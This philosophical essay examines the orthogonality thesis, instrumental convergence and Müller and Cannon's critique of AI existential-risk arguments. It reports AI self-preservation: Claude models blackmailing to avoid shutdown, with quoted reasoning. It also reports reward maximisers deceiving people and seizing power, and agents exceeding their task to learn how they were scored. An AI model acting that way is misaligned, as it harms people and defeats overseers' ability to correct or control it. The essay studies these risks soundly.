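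If Railton is right, a wicked superintelligence could be possible but improbable, which would weaken the case for existential risk without refuting orthogonality. However, evidence about humans is a poor guide to machines, because scientists, like other people, have social instincts and went through a long childhood, and a machine may have neither.

Dung argues that current AI gives some positive support to orthogonality. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function and train the system to maximise it. Training can produce a system that is very good at this for almost any reward function. Video game agents have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points, although it made no sense as a way of playing. In these systems, skill does not determine the goal. Dung leaves open whether this would still be true of a system that can handle a wide range of complex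 real-world tasks, since learning such general abilities might require particular kinds of reward. The final goal of a system trained in some other way is also less clear.

### What would guarantee good conduct

According to Häggström, intelligence guarantees good conduct only if three views are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

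A superintelligence can't learn moral truths if there are none. Even if they exist, it might never learn them, or it might know them and not care. For example, an AI whose only goal is winning at Go could agree that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and carry on anyway.

Häggström concedes that if the Tall Order is true, most of his case that a superintelligence would keep its goal fails, and the paperclip maximiser would probably abandon paperclips for something more in line with morality. He also admits that his answer to Lindenfors has "a bit of circularity to it", because he assumed that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal like maximising paperclips, which would be in doubt if the Tall Order were true.

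The two views this argument relies on both have substantial support among specialists. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism, the view that moral judgement necessarily brings motivation, and 45% favoured externalism, which denies this. One can't multiply 65% by 41% to find out how many hold both realism and internalism, because realists are more likely to be externalists. Many internalists also hold a weaker version, in which moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or in which other motives can override the moral one.

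Even strong internalism may not help. Dung considers the amoralist, who can explain moral theories and give good ethical advice but feels no pull to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such people could exist, but hold that an amoralist who says "killing is wrong" is not making a genuine moral judgement. If a superintelligence says the same words and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist will conclude that it did not really judge killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks is not comforting. In Häggström's terms, the machine would fail at the second step, learning the moral truth, and its skill at ethics papers would not show otherwise.

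Even a superintelligence that obeyed the true morality might not spare us. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the right action is whatever produces the most pleasure. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have reason to convert all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests leaving the Milky Way to humans and animals and converting almost everything else. Müller and Cannon think there are arguments that human extinction, perhaps without harm to anyone, would be ethically best, though they do not advocate it. They add that if those arguments are right, it would be odd to call extinction a "risk".

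Uncertainty about the Tall Order reduces the risk without removing it. As an invented example, give moral realism a 60% chance of being true. If it is, give an 80% chance that any superintelligence could learn the moral truth, and if that holds too, a 30% chance that knowing it would compel good conduct. The chance that all three hold is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 14.4%.

Suppose that the risk of extinction is 10% if the Tall Order is false, and zero if it is true because the true morality favours our survival. The overall risk is then 0.856 × 10%, or about 8.6%. Someone certain of the first two views would still put the risk at 7%, so most of the disagreement is about motivation. The 10% is also invented, but it is close to Häggström's estimate of existential risk from AI over the next hundred years.

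Häggström, following a suggestion from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. If orthogonality is right, the path could settle almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order is right, it always ends at the one true morality. An intermediate possibility is that the path can settle in only a handful of places, some good for us and some terrible. Developers would then have to start the AI close enough to a good one.

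### Teaching a model ethics

Researchers can already study the gap between moral reasoning and conduct in current models. Anthropic tests its Claude models in fictional scenarios where misconduct would serve a goal or prevent a shutdown. In one, the model can blackmail someone over an affair to avoid being decommissioned. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

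The longer version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of what models wrote before blackmailing someone. The model acknowledges that using the affair could count as blackmail and calls it an ethical grey area. It goes ahead, reasoning that its primary goal is to serve American interests and that it could not do so after being decommissioned. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably show why it acts, but this looks a lot like a case of Dung's distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation.

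The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways and measured how often, on average, it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

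Another set of examples worked better still, although in these the AI faced no temptation and only advised a user who had an ethical dilemma. About three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such conversations reduced misconduct to nearly zero. Examples that resembled the tests needed 28 times as much text for the same improvement.

This gives Müller and Cannon some support, because practice in reasoning about other people's ethical problems changed how the model itself behaved. But Claude Sonnet 4 had written the advice with help from extra instructions, and had revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. So before the training, the model could already produce good ethical advice, yet it misbehaved in about a fifth of the tests. The revision mattered a great deal, since without it the misconduct rate after training was still 19%.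 People had also chosen the values in the constitution, so the model did not arrive at them by reflecting on its goals.

The experiment settles very little about a superintelligence. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but acknowledges that its checks cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues mainly tested small and medium-sized models, and they describe aligning superintelligent AI as an unsolved problem. Häggström's paperclip maximiser would be much harder to retrain, because it would understand that the training was meant to change its goal and would have a reason to resist.

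## Whether skill at reaching goals is enough to threaten humanity

In the other half of their dilemma, Müller and Cannon take "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence in both premises. The orthogonality thesis then seems defensible, but it becomes doubtful that a superintelligence would threaten humanity. They grant that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible, though they suspect it would need to understand people, their intentions and their ethics to be so good at reaching its goals.

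### Leaving the board

Superhuman instrumental intelligence already exists in a narrow form. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any human, and nobody thinks it will cause human extinction. Müller and Cannon ask what would have to change for such a system to become a threat, and more skill of the same kind doesn't seem to be enough. A chess program has no information about the world beyond its 64 squares, not even what the pieces look like, so improving it only produces better moves. They call the range of considerations that an agent treats as relevant its *frame*, after the "frame problem" in AI, which is roughly how to specify what matters in a given situation.

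Their example of a machine that leaves its frame comes from Steve Omohundro, an early writer on the goals of advanced AI. He imagines a computer whose goal is to play chess as well as possible. After a lot of self-improvement, it works out that more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and its own survival would all help. It might then study its opponents' psychology, look for ways to weaken them, and conclude that the safest course is to take all the energy for itself or kill everyone.

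Every step serves the original goal, but none is a chess move. The computer becomes dangerous only because it can consider the wider context, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence. People do this all the time. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

They also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, and his problem, to fight and survive, stays much the same throughout. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose the battle in order to win the war.

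This comparison doesn't quite support them. The general reconsiders almost everything except the aim of winning the war. She could also ask whether the war is just, but her skill as a general doesn't depend on asking that. So in their example, someone can be very good at widening the frame without questioning the final goal.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarks that a robot sent to fetch coffee would realise that it can't do so if it's dead. Müller and Cannon would ask why a system that can see that a shutdown matters would not also ask whether its goal matters. They write that "the line seems to be arbitrary" wherever such a system is supposed to stop asking.

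### What a Go machine could think

To illustrate the line, they imagine a vastly improved Go program and list the thoughts that defenders of the standard argument seem to allow it. These two are supposed to be accessible:

- I can win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank to get the money.
- I cannot win if someone turns me off.

These three are not:

- Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.
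- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.
- Some things are more important than my winning at Go.

Häggström replies that "accessible" has two meanings. In the weak sense, a thought is accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true. All five thoughts are accessible in this sense, because humans can consider them and a superintelligence can do whatever humans can. In the strong sense, the machine must also be able to conclude that the thought is true. More intelligence can make a thought less accessible in this sense, since a more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese.

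Whether the machine would accept the thought about killing all humans therefore depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer wins at Go, and "other things being equal" includes the number of wins, then killing everyone has zero utility, and the machine rejects the thought as false by its own standard. If it refers to an objective standard of value, the question of moral realism returns.

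Discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong, Müller explained that he and Cannon had used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain, as Jeremy Bentham did. He said they interpreted the orthogonality thesis to mean that one cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure would be better. A commenter replied, rightly, it seems, that the thesis is not about what agents can consider, and that an agent can consider a proposition without being motivated by it.

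Another commenter tried to show what this would be like from the inside. In the commenter's example, you live in a simulation where everyone else is an unconscious character, and the real human race will be tortured forever unless white wins a certain game of Go. You would gladly bribe the character playing black, and you would take great care to stay alive. You would keep promises to the characters only to protect your reputation. Unlike the Go machine, you would be trying to save humanity. But the example makes the line look much less arbitrary, because a shutdown affects who wins the game and the moral importance of promises does not.

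A limit on what a machine can consider could exist even if it is arbitrary. Müller and Cannon themselves suggest that there may be a continuum, from strictly instrumental intelligence through some widening of frames to unlimited consideration of goals, and they leave open whether engineers could design something in the middle. Such a machine might consider enough to be dangerous without considering enough to be good.

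Häggström goes further and argues that all intelligence is instrumental. He can't think of any part of it that doesn't serve some goal. He suggests that we may be ready to change our goals because we don't know clearly what they are, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have a clear goal. The closest human comparison he finds to such a machine is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

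This removes the ambiguity in "intelligence", but it doesn't fully answer Müller and Cannon. If all thinking serves some goal, then ethical reflection serves one too, perhaps the goal of living well. Müller and Cannon could accept this and still ask why an AI would lack that goal when so many people have it. The answer would have to come from how developers build and train the AI, not from the meaning of "intelligence".

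### A machine that only wants reward

A LessWrong commenter offered AIXI-tl, a superintelligence with a fixed goal, as a counterexample. AIXI-tl is a variant of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learner and planner by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. It then uses the programs' weighted predictions to choose the action with the highest expected total reward.

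*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as starting with essentially no knowledge about our world but with a universal "brain" for learning and planning. No computer could run it. A variant, AIXI-tl, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but would still need far more computation than anyone could ever supply.

Another commenter answered that AIXI can't be used to show that a system can reason about its goals and keep them, because AIXI can't reason about goals at all. Müller and Cannon similarly write in their paper that systems like AIXI have no way to revise their reward function.

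AIXI could predict what a philosopher would say about goals, but it could never replace reward as its standard for choosing actions. That makes it a poor example of general intelligence as Müller and Cannon understand it, but a very pure example of instrumental intelligence, so they still have to explain why it would be harmless.

An agent that was only good at reaching its goals probably wouldn't be safe. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) reviews the reasons to expect AIXI, a theoretical reward-maximising agent, to seek power over people. Suppose its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. AIXI would eventually learn this. If it had any way to take over the world, neutralise everyone who might interfere and give itself the maximum reward from then on, it would find it and use it. *Superintelligent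 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument about reward-maximising agents in general. Even the possibility of tampering with its reward later would give such an agent a reason to deceive people and to stop them from turning it off.

So the answer keeps one half of the dilemma by giving up much of the other. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis from the start, so it doesn't need to leave a frame. If the power station affects its reward, it will learn about the station the same way it learns about the board.

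Müller and Cannon's better response is that AIXI is a piece of mathematics. Müller wrote in the thread that people who picture AI as instrumental intelligence need to explain in more detail what that would be, "given the machines we are creating", and not just appeal to the standard theory of rational choice. AIXI is flawed as a model of a real machine because it treats its own computation as outside the world it predicts. *The Problem with AIXI* explains that it can therefore remain confident that damage to its body will never corrupt its memories. Trainers could lower its reward whenever it lifted an anvil over its head, but it might still not predict what the anvil would do to it. Nobody has proved that AIXI would destroy itself, but this flaw makes it an awkward model for an agent that resists being switched off.

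### How many goals favour power

The standard argument also needs instrumental convergence, the claim that survival, resources and technology are useful means to most goals. Without it, a machine that could leave its frame might still have no reason to do harm. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow uses decision theory to test this claim.

Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. Each possible outcome gets a random number for how well it satisfies her desires. The numbers are independent of one another and have the same average, and Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility. If she has only two acts to choose from, such as acquiring resources and gardening, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

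Over longer or more complicated decisions, three biases appear:

- Sia favours acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability, their random values partly cancel out. Its expected utility varies only half as much as that of an act with a certain outcome (assuming the values follow a normal distribution), so it is less likely to come out on top.
- She tends to preserve her desires. In a simple case, she can keep them and then take whichever of two prizes she prefers, or change them and certainly take the first prize. That makes three possible outcomes. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.
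- She favours choices that lead to more choices. Suppose that each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits nine times out of ten.

Gallow shows that the last bias isn't a drive to survive, though it may sound like one. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. If she can play at most nine rounds, she has ten plans, from taking the safe option at once to playing every round. Nine of them begin with pulling the trigger, so if she is equally likely to adopt any plan, there is a 90% chance that she pulls it in the first round.

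Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people with their projects, yet few try to become one, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the delivery.

A well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues appears to support the opposite conclusion. They found that optimal behaviour for a typical reward function tends to avoid shutdown, because shutdown leads to a single state while staying on leaves many available. This resembles Gallow's bias towards more choices. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Turner and colleagues only conjecture the further step they need to get from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026)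 likewise finds that instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions to support the claim that shutting AI down would be catastrophically difficult.

The weak point in Gallow's result is the random sampling of Sia's desires. It makes her as likely to prefer her own destruction as survival, which is hard to imagine of a system that a company has trained to do a job. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini recommend that both sides pay more attention to the goals that AI systems are most likely to have. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, because Bostrom's argument seems to rely on them, and thinks it fair to suspect that a system trained for a task would be more likely to want to do it. But the usefulness of money and staying in operation depends on the task, since they help little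 with fetching milk and a great deal with running a business for ten years.

Gallow's case is therefore mainly negative, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out. It blocks the direct inference from "any goal is possible" to "catastrophe is the default", but leaves open what particular systems would do. Gallow considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require even that.

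### Danger without general intelligence

Müller and Cannon may have made the standard argument harder to defend than necessary. Their first premise is that superintelligent AI *would* be out of human control. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that most people who worry about it believe only that it *could* be. Müller called this an important point. He confirmed that they had meant "definitely" out of control and conceded that the argument may not need such a strong premise, in which case it "has a different shape".

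The weaker premise makes the instrumental reading easier to defend. A machine certain to defeat every attempt at control might need an almost unlimited ability to widen its frame, but one with a fair chance of doing so may only need to be very good at the relevant tasks. Bales and colleagues suggest calling this "supercapability". A system might run sophisticated misinformation campaigns, develop weapons and make money on the stock market without having a unified general intelligence. Many cheap copies of a less capable system might escape control by cooperating, and people might also hand over power voluntarily, for example by letting AI control military drones.

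Müller answered in the thread that a system has to widen its frame to become an existential risk, and he doubted that a system could do this without being able to reflect on its goals. Widening a frame may not be hard, however. The nonprofit AI evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents went far beyond their assigned task to learn how they were scored.

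Müller and Cannon conclude that if orthogonality holds for instrumental intelligence, the main issue is highly capable instrumental AI that could do significant damage "if designed or used badly". They concede that this may be a catastrophic risk, a category that includes enormous and lasting harm short of extinction, but deny that it would involve general superintelligence or result from a singularity.

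Most of the practical worry remains after this concession. Omohundro's chess computer and the paperclip maximiser are both badly designed instrumental AIs. Preventing such machines takes much the same work whether or not philosophers call them generally intelligent. The concession rules out extinction by this route only if instrumental systems can't widen their frames far enough. Müller and Cannon support that condition with a challenge to their opponents rather than a proof.

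They also say that the control problem would take a very different shape, but they don't describe it. Cohen and colleagues suggest one form it could take. Their variant of AIXI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only its reward for the current episode. The episode ends when the operator leaves, so by the time the system can affect the outside world, it can no longer increase that reward. They prove that it learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor and, given an assumption that they test empirically, that it eventually has no incentive to seek outside power.

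The system is as impossible to run as AIXI, but they hope that developers could carry its safety features over to practical systems. Even a practical version could only do work that fits into one sitting in a sealed room, so it would lose much of the commercial appeal of AI agents, which comes from letting them act in the world for long periods.
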